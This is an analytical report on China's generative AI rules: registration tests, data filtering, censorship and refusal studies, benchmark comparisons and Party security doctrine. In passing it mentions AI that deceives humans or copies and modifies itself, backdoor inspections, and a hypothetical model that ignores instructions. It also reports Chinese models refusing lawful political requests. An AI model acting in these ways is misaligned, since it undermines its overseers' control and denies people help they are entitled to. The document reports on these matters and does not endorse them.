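| Software scans training documents | 5 million (10%) | 98% clean | 100,000 |
| People judge answers | 1,000 | 90% safe | 100 |
| Software judges answers | 1,000 | 90% safe | 100 |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | at least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions to answer | 300 | at most 5% refused | 15 refused |

The second refusal test matters because the easiest way to censor a chatbot is to make it avoid politics altogether. In 2023 a chief executive joked that Chinese models weren't allowed to count to ten, and a model that restricted ought to fail this test. The start-up therefore has to teach its chatbot an acceptable answer about the political system, which takes more work than blocking the subject.

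Chance has little effect on the result of the thousand-question test. A model that answers 92% of the whole bank safely will fall below the 90% pass mark on a random thousand questions about once in a hundred attempts, and a model at 88% will pass about three times in a hundred. The choice of questions matters far more, because the start-up writes the bank itself. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, so the model may be tested on questions it has already practised on. Regulators can use the same methods for their own checks, and a model trained on its maker's questions might do worse on the regulators' questions.

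Under the 2024 document, the start-up can carry out the assessment itself or hire someone else. It marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and must explain any failure. The report can conclude that the company meets the requirements only "partially", though the document doesn't say how the regulator should treat such a company. In a self-assessment, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal matters sign the report. The start-up submits the report with its filing through the local CAC office. Once the service is running, the start-up must show users the model's name and filing number.

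The later standard is looser in several ways. It keeps the 5% limit on sources and the 90% pass mark in its main text, but moves the sample sizes and the percentages for refusals into an appendix "for reference". It also omits two rules from 2024. One required companies that build on someone else's base model to use a registered one. The other banned training on any information that China blocks online, which on a strict reading would have excluded a large part of the foreign web. But the later standard adds a duty to inspect models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

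Companies helped write both texts. The drafters of the 2025 standard include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, along with universities and a police research institute. The Georgetown centre that translated the standard doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts while companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

The 2024 document also urged caution about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and about the use of AI for malware or biological and chemical weapons. But the tests mostly measure the content of single answers, and none of these dangers is named among the 31 risks, so a company can pass every test without examining them.

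### Filters, fine-tuning and open weights

Developers can control content at three points. The first is the training data, which they filter with lists of forbidden keywords, classifiers (small models that sort text into categories) and human spot checks. The keyword list for the assessment should have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly.

The second is fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected examples, which teaches the model what to refuse and how to answer sensitive questions. At least one reviewer must approve each example a company uses to make its model safer.

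The third is the running service. Software checks what users type and can block an answer before it appears, while staff track complaints and policy changes. Under the 2024 document, companies were to take action, such as suspending service, against a user who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets each company set its own thresholds.

The 90% pass mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter, so a company can't pass by putting a strict filter in front of an uncensored model. But the model doesn't have to be perfect. If it gives 100 bad answers to 1,000 hostile questions and a filter catches 95 of them, only five reach the user, and the company avoids further training that might have damaged the model's other abilities.

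Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the effects of the data filtering and the fine-tuning but not the third layer, the filter on the company's servers, and can retrain the model to undo some of what the company taught it. The draft's three-month deadline would have been especially awkward for open models, since a developer can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The China Project thought the deadline could have led to a shortage of such models.

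Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Measures don't distinguish between developers who publish open weights and those who sell access to their models, and warns that students and hobbyists couldn't carry the same duties as a company. In practice, much of the burden falls on whoever runs the public service. According to Mondaq's guide, a company that hosts an unregistered open model on its own servers and offers it to the Chinese public under its own name will usually have to file. If it instead calls a model already registered, it needs only a lighter local procedure. It may no longer qualify for that procedure if it retrains the model heavily, though no rule sets a threshold.

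A developer that only publishes weights may thus have no clear duty to register. But it has a commercial reason to register, because Chinese businesses can build on a registered model with less paperwork.

When a model runs on a phone, its answers needn't pass through the company's servers, so the 2025 standard calls for a filter on the phone itself. The phone checks answers against a keyword list, keeps logs, and updates the list when it goes online. In September 2026 the CAC announced the registration of three such services, from the phone makers Honor and Xiaomi and the AI company StepFun, according to etnet's *網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026).

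### How many have registered, and how well they comply

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed national registration and another 955 applications built on registered models had gone through the local procedure, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). In the first ten months of 2026, 497 more services completed national registration, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

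These figures do not count models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. They also do not show how many applications the CAC rejected or how long the others waited. But registration is clearly no longer limited to a few large companies, and a regulator that wanted to keep chatbots scarce would probably not register about 50 a month.

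Officials do pursue services that skip registration. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against misuse of AI, with unregistered services among its first targets. Mondaq reports that the CAC acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products in the opening phase. That figure covers violations of every kind, so it is a poor measure of how many had failed to register.

The rules on training data seem to have less force. On 6 December the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau published the results of its 2026 inspections of registered models and services. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题* reports that more than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with the source, labelling or use of their training data. IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026) adds that one leading developer had left the qualifications and training of its data labellers entirely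 to contractors. The bureau complained that most operators still focused on making models "say fewer wrong things" and had little verifiable control over how data moved through their systems.

The police may have picked companies they already suspected, so the true share could be lower. But all of the companies had registered models or services, so registration had not ensured orderly training data. Developers seem to concentrate on their chatbots' output, which users and censors can see most easily. If Beijing enforced the data rules strictly, the restrictions would constrain training much more than they do now.

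### Labels, companions, agents and ethics review

The CAC's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require online services to put a visible notice on AI-generated content and a hidden mark in the file's metadata, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of that year's rules. The requirement applies to finished content, so a lab that publishes none has nothing to label.

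The rules on human-like companions have had more visible effects. The CAC opened a draft for comment on 27 December 2025 and adopted the final text with four other departments on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. They cover services that imitate a human personality in continuous emotional interaction with users, and they include special protections for minors, Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reported. They don't cover customer-service bots or workplace assistants. Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

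ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen responded by closing the features that let users create their own AI characters. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and its users protested over lost chat histories, according to China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quoted an analyst who thought the companies were also closing the features to spend less on products with little commercial future. In any case, Alibaba gave up a consumer feature in July and launched its new flagship model, Qwen4-Max, in November, a pattern that Amodei's premise would predict.

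China's policy on AI agents promotes them as much as it restricts them. Joint guidelines issued in May 2026 name 19 uses that the government wants to encourage, including some in scientific research, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). They also set a goal of 70% adoption across major industries by 2027, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. Agents in high-risk fields such as healthcare and public safety face mandatory standards, filing and product recalls, while low-risk fields regulate themselves. In June, a national standard gave agents digital identities, which Cao (2026), in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*, describes as a way to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents. These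 measures govern how people deploy agents and don't limit how capable a lab may make the underlying model.

Ethics review can apply to research itself. In August 2025 the industry ministry and other departments published draft rules for reviewing AI projects. Mondaq's review of the year reports that some projects would need a second examination by experts after passing the first. These included research and development on systems that merge humans with machines, guide public opinion, or make decisions with a high degree of autonomy. The last category could cover a good deal of work on frontier agents.

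Regulators issued the AI Ethical Review Measures on 20 March 2026. According to Latham & Watkins, the measures apply to entities engaged in AI activities, a wider group than companies that serve the public. A strict ethics committee could delay a project before the lab had any product to register, a power that the Interim Measures don't give the CAC. But ethics committees often approve what their own institution wants, so the review may turn out to be a formality.

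## Whether the restrictions slow or weaken Chinese models

Amodei accepted that content restrictions might hold Chinese AI back for a while. In 2023, some people who had studied the new rules expected worse. Qi predicted that screening the training data would make models less robust, that paperwork would distract small companies from fixing bugs, and that nervous users would switch to foreign chatbots, depriving Chinese developers of their feedback. In *A Red Flag?*, Abiri and Huang (2023) argued that Chinese regulators may well have wanted generative AI to slow down, mainly for reasons of domestic politics.

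A deliberate slowdown would be strong evidence that the Party puts control ahead of power. But Abiri and Huang inferred an intention to slow AI mostly from the strictness of the rules and from a Politburo meeting that had stressed AI's risks, even though regulators had just removed several of the strictest demands from their draft.

Whatever the regulators wanted, control could cost a developer capability in four ways, which would leave different traces:

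- Lost training data would leave a model ignorant, mainly about Chinese politics and recent history. Retraining it to stop refusing questions wouldn't bring back facts it had never learned.
- Training effort spent on refusals might dull a model's reasoning or make it refuse harmless requests. Removing the refusals should then raise its scores.
- Delayed launches would deprive companies of revenue and user feedback. The damage should appear mostly in consumer products and shrink as approval becomes routine.
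- Caution among researchers and investors would mean fewer ambitious projects and less money. It would lower scores in every subject, including mathematics, so a test of the finished model couldn't distinguish it from a shortage of chips.

### The wait in 2023

Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, 168 days later. Several other companies, including Zhipu and MiniMax, got permission to release chatbots to the public at about the same time. Alibaba announced its chatbot in April and opened it in September. By then ChatGPT had been available abroad for nine months.

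Regulation caused only part of that wait. The Interim Measures took effect just 16 days before Ernie Bot opened, but Baidu's recorded demonstration in March suggests that the product wasn't ready either. While they waited, companies could learn from invited testers and business customers. They also didn't lose the home market to OpenAI, their strongest competitor, because China had begun blocking ChatGPT in February (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*).

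Approvals have since become much more common. The regulator's figures imply that 64 services completed national registration in 2023. Pan and Xu give 238 for 2024, and by 2026 the rate was about 50 a month. Approval might still delay a new version of a popular chatbot by weeks, but of the four burdens, delay has most clearly matched Amodei's expectations.

### What the models refuse, and what they say instead

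Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. They drew the subjects from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages blocked in China. In Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time.

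A model that was simply weaker should also have done badly on less sensitive subjects. But Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap between the two groups on 30 questions about matters that Chinese sources discuss openly. The language of the question also mattered less than the model's country of origin, so Chinese-language training text can't be the whole explanation. The version of ChatGLM tested, which refused least, dated from before the Interim Measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but it is only one model, with academic origins, and the study can't prove the cause.

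Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. An error like this could come from missing data, but developers can also train a model to avoid a subject so thoroughly that it produces nonsense. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

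In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that distinguishes political control from a general tendency to refuse. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in an invented place. They refused 60% of requests to organise people and 33% of requests to express an opinion. Even when the activity supported the government, they refused more than half of the requests to organise people.

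American models also refused more when the setting was China (23%, against none for the foreign country), so some of the effect is not specific to Chinese developers. These figures come from English prompts. With Chinese prompts, the difference between China and elsewhere was much smaller, partly because the models refused less openly. In 23% of their political answers, they sent the user to official channels or hedged so much that they gave no real help.

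A separate test by Liu and colleagues is more informative about capability. It had the same Chinese models classify the requests instead of fulfilling them. Three of the four did so without refusing, and they correctly distinguished political criticism from organising 95% of the time. Yet the models had refused 42% of requests for anti-government criticism that involved no organising, even though they could generally tell the two apart.

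Newer models refuse less often. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine small open models that can interpret pictures, seven of them Chinese, in 21,708 trials on subjects such as Xinjiang, Taiwan and the 1989 protests. Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the share of answers that promoted the official account rose from 4.8% to 33.0%, while refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%. A typical answer in the newest generation was about four times as long as in the oldest. One model described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue as a military parade that conveyed "grandeur and national pride".

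The generations also differed in size and, in the last case, in architecture, so censorship policy may not explain the whole trend. A better model may recognise more sensitive pictures and so have more chances to apply the official account. Human raters also often disagreed about what counted as official framing. But text models show a similar pattern. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of questions to about 25 models for the testing company Vals AI and found that most of the recent Chinese ones rarely refuse and often endorse Beijing's position instead. DeepSeek's latest model, however, still refused often.

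This change reduces the commercial harm from content control. Users see a refusal as a product failure, while a fluent official answer may satisfy someone who doesn't know better. The registration tests also discourage refusals by limiting how many permitted political questions a model may refuse. Control can therefore get stronger while doing less harm to the product.

The slant is particularly heavy on Taiwan. For *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions in both Chinese and English, and passed only answers that acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government. Qwen3 Max scored zero in both languages and Kimi K2.5 scored 2 in Chinese and 1 in English, while GPT-5.2 got full marks. DeepSeek's chat model scored 5 in Chinese but 1 in English, which Ko interpreted as a sign of propaganda aimed at foreigners. Ten questions are too few to support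 that conclusion, and Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, did most of the scoring. In Ozerov's much larger test, Chinese models were more favourable to Beijing when the question was in Chinese.

### Political control and reasoning skill

None of these studies measured whether the same models were also bad at other tasks. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has measured skill and political slant together. In November 2025 it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The model was also heavily censored in Chinese, agreeing with about 26% of the Party talking points in the test, compared with 7% in English.

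DeepSeek's R1 gives a better comparison because the company released an updated version, R1-0528, in May 2025. The China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media, found that control had already tightened between DeepSeek's V3 model and R1, which was built on it. V3 gave complete answers to 52% of sensitive questions in Chinese, and R1 to 30%. The May update gave more stock answers that read like official statements, and CAISI later called it the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Yet the update outscored the original R1 on seven of CAISI's eight skill tests and was less than a point lower on the eighth. The table shows five of these tests.

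| Test (% solved) | R1 | R1-0528 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (Cybench) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 75.0 | 87.6 | 93.1 | 91.8 |

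Any harm the extra censorship did to R1-0528's performance was small compared with the gains from four months of ordinary progress, though the model might have improved even more without it.

Censorship also does not easily explain the pattern of weaknesses. Filtering out political text should damage general knowledge before it damages hacking ability, but Kimi scored only half a point below GPT-5 on broad knowledge and more than 33 points below it on hacking puzzles. Kimi was slightly ahead in one mathematics competition.

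The pattern was similar in July 2026, when CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put Zhipu's model at 98% on the same mathematics test, against 99% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Chips and the difficulty of preparing for a private test are more plausible reasons for such gaps than content control, because rewriting programs is not a political task. Refusals did not hold the model back in cyber tests either, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks that CAISI used to check its willingness to develop attacks.

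But scores of 98% and 99% leave little room for a difference to show, and these tests include hardly anything about modern Chinese politics, where lost data should do the most harm. A historian or diplomat who relied on GLM-5.2 might have a much worse experience than a programmer.

The most direct test is to remove a model's refusals and measure it again. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions on subjects that China censors. Perplexity reported that it performed about as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning. The lack of a noticeable improvement suggests that the refusals had not been suppressing R1's general ability.

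Perplexity was promoting its own product, and the extra training could have done a little damage that offset a small gain. The experiment also can't undo the filtering of the original training data. Ball and Hackemann (2026) stress in *Position* that changes made after the main training run are comparatively shallow, while a model can't produce information that its developer removed before that run unless someone supplies it later.

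It is unclear how much Chinese developers have removed from their training data. When Ozerov asked Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, the model answered yes and referred to documentation by the United Nations, journalists and academic researchers. A model trained on thoroughly purged data would be very unlikely to give that answer.

Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes another case, in which the company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's model had answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but the new one answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The new model probably learned this in its own earlier training, so the case is better evidence of how poorly censorship spreads through distillation than of what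 DeepSeek's model has learned. Removal can also be incomplete. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen lean less towards Beijing but can still show the original slant.

Testing a model against the content rules takes very little computing compared with training it. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that the CAC expects companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, well above the written standard's minimum of 2,000, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. If a model wrote 1,000 tokens, or fragments of words, in answer to each of 70,000 questions, it would produce 70 million tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 200,000 times as many. Even if the company repeated the whole test a hundred times, the computing would be negligible. The main expense is the staff who write the questions and judge the answers, which is a nuisance for Alibaba and could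 be a serious burden for a company of twenty people.

### Investors, researchers and foreign users

Investors don't appear to be frightened of regulation. According to CAISI's assessment, Zhipu was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion in July. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million, so shareholders were paying roughly 600 times the previous year's sales. Investors who expected regulators to cripple the company wouldn't have paid that. Some good start-ups may still have gone unfunded, which wouldn't show up in the share prices of the companies that survived.

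There is less evidence about how the restrictions affect researchers. A scientist who avoids a project because it might attract the censors leaves no record, and neither refusal rates nor benchmarks would detect the choice. Liu and colleagues found that models refuse much harmless criticism, which fits an industry that errs on the side of caution, though they couldn't tell whether developers chose this or it came from the training data. The lack of evidence doesn't prove that research is unharmed, but any harm hasn't stopped Chinese developers from building models within months of the frontier.

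Censorship may make it harder for Chinese companies to win foreign customers. Free Press Journal's *DeepSeek AI Faces Global Trust Concerns Over China's Censorship & Information Controls* summarises an East Asia Forum article that calls censorship a "stability tax" on China's AI ambitions because it makes companies less trusted. Australia, Taiwan and Italy have barred DeepSeek from government systems. Estimated downloads of its app fell from 171 million in 2025 to 35 million in the first half of 2026, a drop of about 60% at an annual rate.

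Censorship doesn't fully explain that. Governments also worry about where their data goes, and an app that caused a sensation in January 2025 was likely to lose downloads as competitors caught up. Businesses can avoid the censored app by running the open weights themselves. But this effect could last, because foreign governments have no reason to get used to the rules, as Qi's nervous users might.

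### Control as a source of demand

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, argues that political control may speed up innovation, contrary to the usual view, because a state that wants to control its population will buy technology to do it. The paper tests this on facial recognition in China, using almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest.

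"AI-tocracy" shows that local police in China bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area. To test whether the technology worked, the paper uses the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but not what the police bought in earlier years. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest where the police had already bought more of the technology. After winning a police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company released about 49% more software products over the next two years than before, including some for commercial customers. It also became more likely to export. Competitors without contracts suffered no measurable harm.

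Software companies don't decide when a city has protests, so the surge in products is less likely to reflect growth that would have happened anyway. The police still chose their suppliers, though, and counting products doesn't measure the products' quality.

Language models differ from facial recognition in ways that matter for the argument. A police contract can give a facial recognition company access to enormous quantities of surveillance footage, which it needs to improve its systems. The state has no comparable collection of text to offer language model developers, and it makes part of the open web harder for them to use. Chatbots also have to handle political questions from the public, a problem camera systems don't have. The state is a generous customer for facial recognition, but it mainly regulates chatbots, which earn most of their money from businesses and consumers.

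The state can use language models for political control, such as sorting posts or summarising complaints, and this work could bring developers contracts. But refusals can get in the way. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, ByteDance's Doubao was the only model that sometimes refused even to classify requests. It did so 62 times out of 432, always when the request concerned organising people politically in China. A censor would find that model useless, although ByteDance could presumably supply a version without the restriction. *AI-tocracy* is good evidence that repression can finance particular kinds of AI, but much weaker evidence that it will help anyone build AGI.

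### Agents that act without supervision

The best remaining argument that the restrictions will do lasting harm to Chinese models is that agents are harder to censor than chatbots. Software can check a chatbot's answer before the user sees it, but an agent may take hundreds of steps, read foreign websites, write programs and send messages, and it may do damage before anyone checks. Keyword filters also work badly on actions, because an order for 500 identical banners looks the same whether they are for a shop or a protest.

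A filter's false alarms also add up over long tasks. Suppose a filter wrongly stops one step in a thousand and each stop ruins the task. A chatbot that gives a single answer would fail 0.1% of the time. An agent that needs 500 steps would fail with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. A company would have to make the filter far more accurate, apply it to fewer steps, or accept an agent that often fails. The problem gets worse as agents take on longer tasks.

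Current models show little sign of the problem in technical work. When Ozerov ran Chinese models inside software for coding agents, refusals and official positions typically became less common. GLM-5.2 was also willing to carry out cyber tasks in CAISI's tests. But CAISI ran downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filter that Zhipu might apply to a public service in China, so its results show that training hasn't made the model reluctant to act, but not how well it would work behind a strict filter.

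Trouble is more likely in social tasks, such as arranging meetings, running a campaign or managing an online community. These uses are valuable, and the Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested refused requests to organise people nearly twice as often as requests to express an opinion. On a small set of requests with no political content, however, organising raised the refusal rate by only 8 percentage points. A Chinese agent could probably plan a trade fair without much difficulty, but it would be more likely to refuse to organise a residents' petition.

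As models become more capable, this kind of control may harm their performance less. Most of the Chinese models could already distinguish criticism from mobilisation when asked, and a developer could use that ability to supervise an agent far more precisely than a keyword list can. If filters make agents less reliable, users of public AI services in China will be affected first. The rules exempt internal use, so a lab that uses agents to develop its next model needn't apply those filters.

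## National security in Party doctrine and the place of AI in it

Amodei's second premise is that the Chinese state's basic incentives are national security and power, and his third is that its leaders will come to see AI as a source of that power. In Party doctrine, content restrictions are part of national security, so an official who keeps a chatbot from discussing 1989 is carrying out a national security task. Both premises sound as if such restrictions were a separate matter.

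### What the Party counts as national security

Xi Jinping proposed the "overall national security outlook" on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a Party body that he chairs. Xi originally named eleven fields of security, which went well beyond the military and territory to include culture, ecology and technology. By April 2026 there were twenty, according to the Hong Kong newspaper column *高质量推进香港国家安全教育* (范, 2026).

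Political security outranks the other fields. In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, a 2024 article for the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi*, State Security Minister Chen called it the "lifeline" of national security and wrote that officials must put it first. Chen divided it into the security of the regime, the political system and ideology. Censorship belongs under ideology. On this view, a chatbot that contradicts the Party's account of history to millions of people is a security problem even if no foreign government is involved.

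The Party would therefore not recognise a choice between national security and content control. It might face a choice between political and external security, but these are hard to separate because Chen blames foreigners for much of the trouble at home. The 2024 article described the unrest in Hong Kong as a "color revolution", the Party's term for an uprising that foreigners have stirred up. It helps to classify a threat by what it endangers, regardless of its origin. A forged video that discredits the Politburo endangers political security even if someone made it abroad, and the theft of a missile design endangers external security even if the thief is Chinese.

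The other formula that officials constantly repeat is "coordinating development and security". In *Qiushi* in April 2026, Chen (2026) repeated Xi's image of the two as wings of one body, and called development the "primary task" and national security the "number one priority". Because both come first, the formula doesn't tell an official which to choose. Chen also wrote, in a single sentence, that security won't last without development and that development won't last without security. An economic planner can use the first claim to defend their position, and the security ministry can use the second.

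Amodei's argument needs external security to prevail when it conflicts with political security, but the written doctrine puts political security first. That counts against premise 2, though less than it might seem to, because a Party that lost a war or fell far behind economically could also lose power. An official can therefore defend almost any strategic technology on political grounds. Chen did something like this in a 2024 article, calling scientific self-reliance a strategic support for national security and urging the country to combine new productive forces with new fighting power. The doctrine is good evidence of which aim leaders would name if they had to choose, but poor evidence of how often they think they face that choice.

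### Where the two kinds of security agree

Domestic chips serve both purposes, because Washington can't cut off the supply and officials needn't worry about what a foreign manufacturer has hidden in the hardware. 吕 (2026), a researcher at the State Council's think tank, argues in *把高水平科技自立自强作为战略支撑* that a high level of self-reliance gives China control over its technological choices and so the initiative in great-power rivalry. But Huawei still produces far less computing power than Nvidia, so a developer that had to use Chinese chips would train weaker models for some years. This is a conflict between external strength now and external strength later, and it doesn't involve censorship.

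Surveillance also serves both aims. Software that can follow a protester through a city can probably be adapted to follow a vehicle near a border, and *AI-tocracy* found that police contracts can strengthen the companies that win them. The "AI+" initiative covers public safety, law enforcement and the policing of the internet, according to a summary by the translator Cowhig (2026), in *2026*. In surveillance, the state can pursue both aims without sacrificing either, and neither requires anything close to AGI.

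### A model that nobody fully controls

The harder case is a very capable model that nobody fully controls, such as one that finds software flaws better than any human team but sometimes ignores its instructions. If a Chinese developer trained such a model, the PLA would want it, because American models might otherwise find the holes in Chinese networks first. The Party would have an extra reason to hesitate, because whichever company, ministry or general ran the model would hold a power that the rest of the leadership might be unable to check.

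Some of the dangers of AI threaten both political security and China's strength against other states. A model that humans could not control could wreck China's own power grid, so even a leader who cared only about competing with other states would be careful with it. Caution about loss of control is therefore weak evidence that political security comes first.

A model that follows soldiers' instructions well but gives politically awkward answers would be a better test. Military planners might ask how people in Taiwan would react to a blockade. A model trained to give the official account of Taiwan could produce a reassuring answer that is badly wrong. A candid model would help the planners, but its answers would include statements that no public chatbot in China is allowed to make.

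The Party can avoid this conflict by giving a small group of trusted people what it denies to everyone else. Senior officials have long received internal digests of foreign news that the public can't read. The content rules exempt internal use, so an uncensored model for a few hundred analysts wouldn't break them. The conflict is serious only when a model's value depends on very many people using it, or on letting it act with little supervision.

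### Chen Yixin's articles of April and September 2026

Chen's April article surveys threats and turns to AI at the end. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) sorts the threats into foreign-backed subversion, coercion by hegemonic powers, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest. On the technology contest, Chen wrote that competition between great powers had reached its most intense period, one of "close-quarters combat". Chen also wrote that the American and Israeli war on Iran had shown that AI could combine intelligence, advise commanders, identify targets, support operations and shape what people believe. These points take up two or three sentences in a survey that also covers arms sales to Taiwan, rare earths, sea lanes and oil.

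Five months later, on 13 September, the CAC's magazine published an entire article by Chen on building a security barrier for AI. He opens by calling AI the main battlefield of global technological competition and a new arena for strategic rivalry between great powers, in a passage reprinted in 财新网's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026). He then lists six risks, and 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) gives the Chinese text of each.

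| Risk, in Chen's order | What Chen described | Security mainly at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Political rumour | Forged video, AI-written posts, armies of automated accounts | Political |
| Cyberattack | American models that find and exploit software flaws | External |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign agencies' data mining, Chinese users of foreign AI | External |
| Technological monopoly | Entity lists, export controls, closed-source models | External |
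| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility | Domestic order |
| War | AI in intelligence, decisions and targeting | External |

Chen lists political rumour first, but doctrine requires political security to come first, so the order shows little about what worries Chen most. Chen warns that "hostile forces" will use AI to produce rumours cheaply and in bulk. Kyle Chan of Brookings says in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros de* (2026) that officials fear, for example, a fake announcement by Xi that spreads before anyone can deny it. None of the six risks concerns the answers of Chinese chatbots, which the registration tests are mostly about. Even Chen's most political fear therefore gives China little reason to slow its developers, since doing so would not stop a forger abroad and catching forgeries may require good AI.

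Chen supported the point about rumour by citing figures of more than 500 million AI users in China and over 140 trillion tokens a day. That is about 280,000 tokens per user a day, far more than anyone could read. Much of the traffic must come from companies' software and from agents, so the figures fit an economy that uses AI as a tool at least as well as they fit one in which half a billion people chat with it.

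On cyberattack, Chen wrote that Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber marked a new phase of "AI versus AI". Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China or mention China's own offensive operations. Chen's passage on cyberattack comes closest to giving a reason for wanting a frontier model, because a defender with much weaker AI will probably lose to attackers who use the best AI. Chen didn't explicitly draw that conclusion, however. The remedies China Daily reported were a supervision platform, stronger security reviews, new laws, and research on the principles of AI, chips and software.

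The passage on espionage concerns leaks as well as spies. Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products, and an open-source agent nicknamed "lobster", which became a craze in early 2026, could let outsiders control a user's device. An obvious remedy for the first problem is for people to use Chinese models. This would serve external security by protecting secrets and political security by keeping conversations within reach of the censors, and it would also bring Chinese developers customers.

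The complaint about monopoly is about American export controls, though Chen named no country. To make China self-reliant, the article calls for work not only on chips but also on development frameworks (the software on which engineers build models), pools of national and local data, and the network that sends computing work from the crowded east to data centres in the west, as Lianhe Zaobao reported. Little of this is specific to frontier models, since a hospital group or a carmaker would need most of it too.

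In the passage on war, Chen repeats April's five military uses almost word for word, then adds that whoever uses algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative, and that AI is changing from a supporting actor on the battlefield into a "key role". The minister clearly thinks AI is a source of military power. But the example is an American and Israeli campaign, and the uses are narrow ones such as recognising targets.

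The six risks do not include a model escaping its makers' control, the danger that dominates the American debate. The closest Chen comes is a remark that automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible. This may be because he runs a spy agency, whose job is to look for enemies. Beijing does not ignore the subject, since the next day the CAC published a new version of its AI governance framework that named "loss of control" as a core risk, as Martin reported.

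Four of the six risks are mainly external, which may also reflect the author's job more than the leadership's priorities. The timing matters too, because Xi was due to meet Donald Trump in Washington on 24 September, after talks between officials on AI safety. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told Infobae that Beijing was drawing a red line in advance and would never trade data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement. That "never" is a strong conclusion to draw from one article. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* offers a more cautious reading, that Chen views the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

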